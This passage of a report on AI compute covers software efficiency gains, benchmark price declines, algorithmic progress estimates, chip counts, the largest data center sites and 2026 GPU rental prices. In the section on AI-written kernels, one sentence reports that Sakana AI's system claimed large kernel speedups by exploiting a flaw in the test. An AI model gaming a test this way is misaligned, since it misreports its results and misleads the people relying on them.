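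Software determines how much of the modelled capacity operators can use. In the Kimi K3 test, the GB300 reached half of its modelled throughput. If software caused the whole shortfall, fixing the software would double the output, a slightly larger gain than the factor of 1.8 from memory and system design.

Tests that change only one thing give a better idea of the size of each effect:

| Test | What changed | Gain |
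|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X serving Qwen3.5, February to May 2026 | Software | 19 times |
| Nvidia GB200 with fast responses, over four months | Software | up to 5 times |
| Nvidia B200 serving DeepSeek R1, in a rack of 72 instead of a server of 8 | System design | 4.4 times |

The GB200 figure is Nvidia's own, reprinted in IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026). The other two come from Wing VC. The software gains are large because both chips were new and their software was immature. A 19-fold gain every three months would compound to 130,000-fold in a year, so extrapolating from it would be a mistake. Training software improved much less in the MLPerf tests, by 20% to 85%, because it had less room to improve.

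Manufacturers' headline figures usually combine all of these effects. IT-Online repeats Nvidia's claim that a GB300 produces tokens at as little as 1/35 of the cost of the Hopper generation. Nvidia found the largest difference where users want very fast responses, which is where Hopper servers perform worst. The gain would be smaller for ordinary use.

Artificial Analysis now measures agentic capacity directly. Its benchmark replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can support per megawatt while responding fast enough. Nvidia reports that the GB300 supports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. Li's index gives the GB300 eight times the H200's capacity per chip, but it draws about twice the power, so it would have only four times the capacity per megawatt. Better software on the GB300 may explain part of the difference. However, the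 recorded sessions average about 27,000 tokens, much shorter than those in Li's model, and the result depends on how fast the responses have to be.

### Falling prices for a fixed result

The price of achieving a fixed result shows how algorithmic efficiency improves, once other causes of price changes are removed. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines old price lists with records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks. Multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens gives the cost of running a benchmark. The token count matters because newer models often reason at length before they answer. If a newer model costs a tenth as much per token but uses four times as many tokens, running the benchmark costs 40% as much.

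The data run from April 2024 to November 2025. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted this equation:

> log(cost) = *a* + *b* × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + *c* × time

The coefficient *c* measures how fast cost changes among models with the same score, and that cost falls by a factor of e^(−*c*) each year. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both cost and score.

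To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation for open-weight models. Anyone can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Finally, they divided the result by the improvement in hardware.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, all models | Open-weight models | After hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 times (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2 times (1.5 to 6.8) |
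| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 times (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3 times (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 times (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | too few models |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Gundlach and colleagues summarize these results as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of about 3. For software engineering, there is too little data to be confident that prices fell at all.

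The hardware adjustment is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the cost of a fixed amount of computing fell by 30% a year, so they divided by 1.43. But in the Epoch AI analysis they cite, performance per dollar rose by 30% a year, and dividing by 1.3 would leave 3.5 for GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.45, before adjusting for inflation, gives 3.2 again. From mid-2024, however, buyers were switching to Blackwell, and the performance per dollar of the average chip they bought roughly doubled each year. If the chips that served these models had improved that fast, only 2.3 would be left. Many providers were still using older chips, so the right figure is probably in between.

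The price decline that remains after these adjustments reflects models that need less arithmetic as well as better batching, caching and kernels. The calculation can't separate these effects, so multiplying the factor of 3 by a separate gain from serving software would count that gain twice.

The choice of models matters even more. When Gundlach and colleagues included all the open-weight models, even those that an earlier model had beaten, they found no measurable progress on GPQA Diamond. The hardware-adjusted factor was 0.85, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.7. They suggest that many developers were optimising for something else, such as speed or other tasks.

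Prices have fallen fastest for difficult tasks. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. This helps explain why an estimate Epoch AI published in October 2026 is higher. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, Epoch AI found that the cost of answering a GPQA Diamond question with a model that scores at least 81.25% has fallen 13-fold a year, close to Altman's tenfold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls this decline the fastest of any transformative technology, but the AI data go back only to 2023, and Epoch AI extrapolated the earlier years. The 13-fold fall also reflects cheaper hardware and lower margins.

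The best results have become more expensive at the same time. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the leading models were larger and reasoned for longer. At a constant cost, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast as they did overall.

### The dispute over algorithmic progress

Other researchers measure the compute needed to train a model instead of the price of running it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This means it fell by a factor of almost 3 each year, which is close to the adjusted price estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes this agreement as support for both figures. It combines four estimates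 of efficiency progress and gives half the weight to the price-based estimate, although that estimate is notably lower than some of the others.

It isn't clear that a steady stream of inventions produced this trend. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and a partly different team started from an estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known innovations from small models and found that the innovations explained less than a 10-fold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature still left the total below 100-fold.

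Most of the rest came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. To use invented figures, if a transformer is 5 times as efficient as an LSTM in a run of 10^17 FLOP, and that advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, then it is 320 times as efficient in a run of 10^23 FLOP, even though nobody has improved the algorithm. With effects of this kind included, the team could explain a 6,930-fold gain. If they are right, measured algorithmic progress depends partly on growth in compute and would slow if that growth slowed.

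Much higher estimates come from measuring how quickly others catch up with a model. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, one can track the least training compute any model has needed to reach it. Between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages the scores.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such a fall. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in April 2025, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for the same ability would fall 40-fold in a year. But the newer model used many more tokens because it reasons at length before it answers. With a similar cost per token, it was more expensive to run, which offset part of the saving in training.

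The catch-up estimates are also sensitive to individual models. Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the score levels, using an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. Algorithms can't have improved that much in a week. For single score levels, estimates of the yearly factor range from 2 to almost 30,000.

Better data also explains part of the catch-up. Developers train small models on text written by larger ones, a form of distillation, and prepare models for the kinds of questions in benchmarks. This reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, but someone has to train the large model first, so it may do little to help a leading company get further with a given amount of compute.

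| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Accuracy at predicting text | 2012 to 2023 | about 3 times, in training compute |
| Gundlach and colleagues, adjusted | Benchmark score | 2024 to 2025 | about 3 times, in running cost |
| Gundlach and colleagues, unadjusted | Benchmark score | 2024 to 2025 | 5 to 10 times, in running cost |
| Epoch AI, as Tom's Hardware reports it | 81.25% on GPQA Diamond | since 2023 | 13 times, in running cost |
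| Catch-up by the most efficient model | Score on an index of benchmarks | 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times, in training compute |

The 5 to 13 times figure is right for estimating how cheaply a customer can get today's results next year. For a leading company's own progress, the evidence better supports about 3 times a year, though only up to 2025.

Progress may have sped up since then. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's record of how well its models predict the company's own code during the first stage of training. The prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs, better data and better algorithms all reduce this error, so the factor of seven isn't an estimate of algorithmic efficiency. But standard scaling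 laws would have suggested a slowdown, so 3 times a year may be too low for 2026.

### Development tools, ports and AI-written kernels

Nvidia released CUDA, its system for programming GPUs, in 2007. Most AI developers don't write CUDA themselves but describe a model in a few lines of PyTorch, which Meta created, or Google's JAX. These tools choose or generate the kernels, the programs that run on the GPU. In 2021, OpenAI released Triton for people who need a new kernel but don't want to manage every detail of the chip's memory. OpenAI showed that fewer than 25 lines of Triton could match the speed of Nvidia's own library at multiplying 16-bit matrices.

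In principle, these tools let a model run on any chip that has a suitable compiler, the program that translates code into the chip's own instructions. Google provides one for TPUs and Amazon has one for Trainium, while AMD offers ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA. But a model that runs correctly on a new chip may run very slowly. In February 2026, AMD's MI355X ran at about 5% of the speed it reached in May, so its buyers were getting little of its rated performance.

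A port can also introduce errors. Anthropic serves its Claude models on Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces part of a decline in the quality of Claude's answers to a bug in the TPU compiler, which sometimes excluded the most likely next token when the model generated text. A company that uses three kinds of chips has to find and fix such problems on each of them.

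The cost of adapting software to a different chip determines which companies can benefit from cheaper chips. Suppose a company would spend $10 million a year to adapt and maintain its software for a chip that would cut its computing bill by 25%. Switching pays off only if the bill is above $40 million a year. If AI agents reduced the cost of adapting and maintaining the software to $1 million a year, switching would pay off for any company with a bill above $4 million. More developers could then use the chips that are cheapest or easiest to get, although the total number of chips would not increase.

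AI systems have been writing useful kernels since at least 2025. That May, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs, had made a kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster. This shortened Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of it. AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%, and it cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

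Such results need careful checking. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system had written kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones, but later found that the system had exploited a flaw in the test.

A public competition, the NanoGPT speedrun, provides a longer record. Participants try to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. The time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about three minutes in January 2025, a 15-fold gain on the same hardware. Some of the gain came from better kernels and lower precision, and some from changes to the model and training method, so even this controlled test mixes higher utilisation with algorithmic efficiency. METR classified the 77 records set up to March 2026 by where the ideas came from, and AI agents have begun to contribute, according to 4o4-ai.

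There is no trend to report for ease of use because no public series tracks how long it takes to port software between chips, what porting costs or how many developers can program each kind of chip. The share of computing done on chips from companies other than Nvidia is a poor substitute because it also depends on prices and supply. An estimate of available compute can therefore include easier porting as a scenario, but not as a yearly growth factor.

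## Count the AI supercomputers and the chips in them

Better software multiplies what the installed chips can do, so estimating the available compute also requires counting the chips. No official count exists, and data center owners rarely disclose what hardware they have. Analysts therefore estimate the number of chips from chip makers' revenue or by looking for the data centers themselves.

### From revenue to chips

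Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia's chips from the company's quarterly revenue from data centers. It subtracts the 15% to 20% that comes from cables and switches, and a few percent for software and cloud services. It then uses remarks by Nvidia's executives to divide the rest roughly among chip types, and divides the revenue from each type by an estimated price to get the number of chips.

In the quarter that ended in late January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from its new Blackwell chips. About 71% of that quarter fell in 2024:

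> Blackwell chips sold in the quarter: $11 billion ÷ $37,000 = 297,000
>
> Sold by the end of 2024: 71% of 297,000 = 211,000
>
> In H100-equivalents: 211,000 × 2.53 = 534,000

Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists 201,000 chips, or 508,000 H100-equivalents, for the last quarter of 2024. The deduction for software probably explains most of the 5% difference. The chip price affects the count more, since Epoch AI considers prices from $33,000 to $42,000 plausible, which gives between 262,000 and 333,000 chips for Nvidia's quarter.

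Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so their number can be estimated from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking was about $20 billion in 2025. Custom processors made up about 65% of that, and Google bought perhaps 90% of them, for roughly $12 billion. But the price of a TPU varies more than fourfold between models, and Google doesn't disclose how many of each it buys. When Epoch AI revised its model to assume a faster switch to advanced TPUs, the estimated number of chips rose by 5% and their total computing capacity by 36%.

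Companies occasionally disclose figures that can be used to check estimates of chip counts. Epoch AI's model undercounted Nvidia's Blackwell chips but overcounted its Hopper chips, by about 8%. Amazon's chips were harder to count. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, mainly by counting those at two large sites and guessing what share of the total those sites held. A month later Amazon put the number at just over 1.4 million.

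### From satellite images to chips

In satellite images, a large AI data center differs from a warehouse in having cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI learns of most sites from news reports and company announcements, then studies images and local permits. Diesel generators pollute the air, so their owner normally needs a permit that states their number and size. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, Epoch AI's researchers found Amazon and Microsoft data centers by accident.

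Cooling equipment indicates how much power a building uses, because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. An image of Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimates from the number and size of the fans that the towers can remove 210.5 megawatts (MW) of heat. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to 212 MW.

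The next step is to turn power into chips. Oracle owns the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI uses it. Six sources put the power of each building there at 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147. With its standard overheads, the calculation for a building full of GB200 chips is:

> Power for computing equipment: 147 MW ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW
>
> Chips: 105 MW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) = 50,300
>
> H100-equivalents: 50,300 × 2.53 = 127,000

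The 1.4 is the peak PUE, and the 1.74 combines the overheads for the rest of the server and the network (1.53 × 1.14). Each chip is rated at 1.2 kilowatts. Eight such buildings would hold 402,000 chips, or 1.02 million H100-equivalents. That agrees with a Financial Times report of 400,000 chips for the site and with Epoch AI's latest estimate of 1.019 million H100-equivalents. The site's developer had already published information on the number of chips, so this isn't a blind test.

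Epoch AI's model for estimating a data center's power from its cooling equipment gave results between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence. Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data, so errors at new sites may be larger. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, so the model can't estimate their power.

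The database is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimated that it covered 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, 44% across 86 sites in September, and 46% by December 3. The 90% interval for the December figure is wide, at 30% to 79%, partly because the world total is based on the estimates of chip sales and carries over their errors. Comparing the totals in successive versions of the database overstates growth, because many of the added sites already existed and the researchers have only just found them.

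### Leading systems from 2019 to 2025

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, has the longest record of individual systems, with data on 501 of them from 2019 to early 2025. It defines an AI supercomputer as a system that is on a single campus, has chips suited to AI, and has at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The threshold rises as hardware improves, so a machine that qualified in 2019 might be far too small in 2025.

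To measure growth, the researchers used the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they started running:

| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | Yearly factor |
|---|---|
| Computing performance, at 16 bits | 2.5 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 |
| Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation | 1.9 |
| Power | 2.0 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 |

The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6 times a year, contributing equally to the roughly 2.5-fold annual growth in the supercomputers' total performance. Cost and power each roughly doubled every year. Performance grew faster than cost, so each dollar of hardware bought about 32% more computing every year. Performance per chip also grew faster in these systems than in AI chips in general, where it grew 1.38 times a year at 16 bits, probably because the supercomputers' owners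 bought the newest designs.

The growth rate of 2.5-fold a year depends heavily on the starting point. In January 2019 the most powerful machine was Summit, a US government supercomputer with 27,648 chips. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and more than 50 times the performance. Performance grew only about 1.9-fold a year between the two. Summit was one of several machines from 2017 and 2018 that performed well above the later trend, and scientists used them mainly for research other than training large AI models.

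Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. The data include few of Google's machines because Google publishes little about them. A trend for the largest systems can still be roughly right if most of the missing systems are small, but the sum of the 501 systems in the data is not a world total.

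### The largest sites in 2026

Colossus needed about 300 MW in March 2025. Its successor, Colossus 2, has reached 1,246 MW and almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Over these 20 months, the largest site's computing capacity grew 7.4-fold and its power about fourfold. This is in line with Epoch AI's finding that, since 2024, the computing capacity of record sites has doubled every seven months and their power every ten months.

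These are the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database, with the power of their computing equipment:

| Site | Owner | Main users | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
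| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

New Carlisle uses 26% more power than Abilene but has 20% less computing capacity, because its Amazon Trainium2 chips do less computing per watt than Abilene's Nvidia chips. Ranking sites by power can therefore give a different order from ranking them by computing capacity.

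The largest site's computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in Pilz and colleagues' data. The largest sites may be growing faster than they used to, but the evidence is weak. The fit uses only ten records, and when Epoch AI varied their sizes and dates at random to allow for errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. The record also rises in jumps, and in June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

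The 99 sites now in the database have a combined capacity of 15.7 GW for computing equipment, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overheads, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. If the sites hold 46% of the world's AI compute and the rest runs equally efficiently, the world's total capacity is about 44 GW. The 90% interval for that share gives a range of 26 to 68 GW. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity, or 27 to 35 GW for the central estimate.

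### Why the growth rate fell from 3.3 to 2.5

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October it reported that the same measure had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The January headline, however, presented the result as growth in total capacity.

The main reason for the difference is the starting date. Sales of AI chips surged in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The data behind the January estimate show how unusual that year was. This table includes only Nvidia and Google, since the data for other makers don't begin until 2024:

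| Quarter | H100-equivalents sold | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2022 | 91,000 | |
| Last quarter of 2023 | 534,000 | 5.9 times |
| Last quarter of 2024 | 1,521,000 | 2.9 times |

A single trend line from 2022 averages the surge with the slower growth that followed, while a line from 2024 leaves the surge out. The 90% interval for the January estimate, 2.7 to 4.1, doesn't include 2.5. The interval measures how far the quarters scatter around one constant rate, so it doesn't show whether the rate has changed.

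Changes in coverage probably also raised the January figure a little. Adding AMD, Amazon and Huawei, whose earlier sales are missing, raises the 2024 figure from 2.9 to 3.6. In Epoch AI's table, these makers account for 25% of the computing capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024, partly because the figure for Amazon was too high. Epoch AI thought the effect on its trend was minimal because it put their share of production in early 2024 at less than 10%.

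The growth rate fell from 2.9 to 2.5 either because growth slowed further after 2024 or because revisions to the data lowered the rate. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowing may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

Even a correct growth rate for sales is the wrong one for the total stock. Suppose that chip makers sell 10 units of computing capacity in the first year, and that yearly sales then grow sixfold once and 2.5-fold every year after that:

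| Year | Added | Growth in additions | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | 10 | |
| 2 | 60 | 6.0 times | 70 | 7.0 times |
| 3 | 150 | 2.5 times | 220 | 3.1 times |
| 4 | 375 | 2.5 times | 595 | 2.7 times |
| 5 | 938 | 2.5 times | 1,533 | 2.6 times |

The total grows faster than the additions for several years because little stock is left over from the early years. The two rates gradually converge as long as additions keep growing steadily. If sales stayed at 375 after the fourth year, the total would still rise by 63% in the fifth. A forecaster who looked only at the total could therefore miss that sales had suddenly stopped growing.

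### What a count of sales misses

Data for the newest quarters are often incomplete. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, using Nvidia data that ended in October 2025. By May, Epoch AI had raised the figure for the end of 2025 to about 20 million.

If the assumed delays are right, between a fifth and two fifths of that capacity wasn't running yet. Epoch AI's more detailed model of CoreWeave suggests a smaller share there. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100-equivalents running and another 71,000, or 8% of what it owned, waiting for power. The worldwide share is probably higher because many chips are still with server makers when Nvidia books the sale.

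Retired chips have had little effect on the total so far. In the January data, all the AI chips Nvidia and Google sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If owners had scrapped all of them by the end of 2025, the total of 20 million would have fallen by 8%. Retirement will matter more if sales stop growing, because old chips will then make up a larger share of the stock.

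The sales figures include smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them to somebody. But the buyer on record isn't the final owner, so the figures don't show where those chips are. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of US export controls. Chinese customers had bought only about 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia through official channels since 2022, so they may well have obtained more through smuggling. The upper estimate equals 8% of all capacity sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

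Estimates of China's production differ even more. According to Epoch AI, the US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000. The lower figure may cover only chips produced entirely within China's supply chain. Epoch AI used customs records and estimates of domestic production to calculate that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Pilz and colleagues found 15% in China and 75% in the United States, but for a much smaller set of systems and an earlier period.

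A chip's location doesn't determine who can use it, either. Some Chinese companies reportedly rent advanced American chips in data centers abroad, which US rules still allowed in early 2026. The sites researchers have identified within China are small by American standards. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of roughly 100,000 H100s, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

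### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI also estimates how much each leading developer was using in December 2025, whether it rented the chips or its parent company owned them:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
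|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosures that the data centers it rents had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert power into computing capacity, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, with some delay. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled each year, while its computing capacity roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more computing per watt.

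The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain. Google has said that about half of its machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's Gemini models. Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users. Neither company publishes how much capacity is left for its AI laboratory.

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world's running capacity if chips take one quarter to install, or 51% if they take two. Epoch AI thinks the share is probably below half. The rest serves smaller AI developers, recommendation systems, and models for uses such as biology, robotics and image generation.

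A company can also get more compute by renting existing supercomputers, which adds nothing to the world total. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. This left SpaceXAI with less compute for its own models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

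Universities and governments have fallen far behind companies. In Pilz and colleagues' data, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. The performance of leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year over that period, compared with 2.7-fold for companies' systems.

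## Check for shortages that keep cheaper inputs from becoming more compute

Universities and most small AI companies rent the chips they use. Their rents rose steeply in 2026, even though each new generation of chips offered more computing per dollar of purchase price. In the long run, owners must charge enough to cover the purchase price and running costs. But the rent at any moment depends on what customers will pay for the chips already running, because owners can't add many more within a few months.

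### Why rents can rise while costs fall

Suppose, with invented figures, that chip owners have 100 million chip-hours to rent out each month and customers spend $200 million a month whatever the price. The rent is $2 an hour. A year later customers spend $600 million a month, but capacity has only doubled to 200 million hours because many new data centers aren't ready. The rent is now $3, even if the cost of providing an hour has fallen from $1.50 to $1. If capacity then grows to 500 million hours while spending stays the same, the rent falls to $1.20.

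The gap between rent and cost was large in 2026. In Epoch AI's model, a GB200 chip costs a large cloud company $2.02 for every hour of the year. An owner who rented it out 71% of the time would need to charge $2.85 an hour to break even. In September the B200, the Blackwell chip inside the GB200, rented for $6.75 an hour.

### Rental prices through 2026

The trading platform Ornn publishes a widely quoted index of rents. The index uses only completed transactions, according to *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026).

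Rents for the H100 and B200 fell during the first quarter to about 23% below their January level, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). The B200 recovered first. In *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) put the Blackwell rent at $4.08 in mid-April, 48% higher than two months earlier. The H100 rent stayed fairly steady until early May, reached a record on May 25 and then slipped by 3% to 9%, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). The H200 rent jumped in late May, then fell by about a quarter, and was rising again in October.

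These readings of Ornn's index come from Tunguz, LeoDex, FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026) and 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*:

| Date in 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | | $2.03 | $2.31 |
| Late April | | $3.15 | $4.95 |
| May 25 | $2.94 | | |
| Mid-June | | $3.47 to $3.78 | |
| Early August | $2.69 | | |
| September 7 | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |

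Rent for the H100, which was four years old by September, rose 22% in a month. 정 attributes the rise to companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips and rented older ones instead. The H100 was still far cheaper to rent than in early 2024, when the rent was around $8, according to LeoDex.

Rents on longer contracts rose while short-term rents were mostly falling. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of 38%. The 30% increase that Epoch AI reported for the first months of 2026 fits these contract prices much better than it fits Ornn's index. By October the one-year rent had risen 60% in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

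Contract terms also got stricter. Tunguz reports that CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% in the spring and began requiring contracts of at least three years. By September, startups that used to reserve capacity for one year often had to commit to three and pay 30% to 40% in advance, according to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200*. A rental index doesn't include these changes, so it understates how hard it had become for a small company to get chips.

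### Two versions of the same increase

In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published a comparison of rents with those of January, using Ornn's data. News reports give two different sets of increases:

| Chip | *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* | Asianet Newsable |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 143% | 160% |
| B200 | 111% | 120% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 73% | 65% |
| H100 | 54% | 35% |
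| A100 | 9% | an unspecified increase |

Asianet Newsable also gives the range of 9% to 143%, but describes it as the gap between actual rents and the rents expected if chips lost value evenly over six years. That can't be right for the A100. On that schedule, a chip loses about 14% of its original value between January and late October, so a rent that stayed level would be at least 16% above the schedule, and a rent that rose would be even further above it.

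The first version is more consistent, but only Ornn's prices on two stated dates would show which is correct. If $2.31 was the B200's low point and 23% below its January rent, the chip started the year at about $3.00, and the September price was 125% higher. Either version could fit that increase, because rents kept changing in the following weeks. In both versions, H200 and B200 rents more than doubled, but neither version gives a reliable precise figure for the H100.

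### Transaction, advertised and implied prices

In mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour on one measure and $3.53 on another. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) explains that the lower figure is an index of completed rentals from neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI chips. The index gives larger rentals more weight and limits the effect of outliers. The higher figure is a preliminary median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers, logged on October 16, before the week it covers had ended. An advertised rate may have attracted no customers, and large customers can negotiate a discount.

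Analysts also infer implied prices from other market data. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied rents on November 28 of $2.95 for the H100, $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the newer B300. Around the same time, Liquid Compute's index put the B300 at $7.19, a third lower. SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* combines a weighted average of cloud and marketplace prices with surveys of contract prices.

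The choice of index can change the trend as well as the level. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites the data company Silicon Data, whose figure for the B200 rose 10% to 20%, from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August. (TecnoAndroid miscalculates this rise as 50% to 80%.) Ornn's B200 price more than doubled in the same year. A growth rate is only meaningful within a single series, because taking the first price from Ornn and the last from EconoTimes would make the B200's rent appear to quadruple between March and November.

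### Signs of easing in November

NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* summarises the evidence in The Information's November 30 article "Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates". An executive at an inference company said multi-year rental rates for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% in recent weeks. Eugene Cheah, chief executive of Featherless AI, had signed three- to five-year leases on two Blackwell models at rates up to 20% below October's average. At an event for trading chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% to buy.

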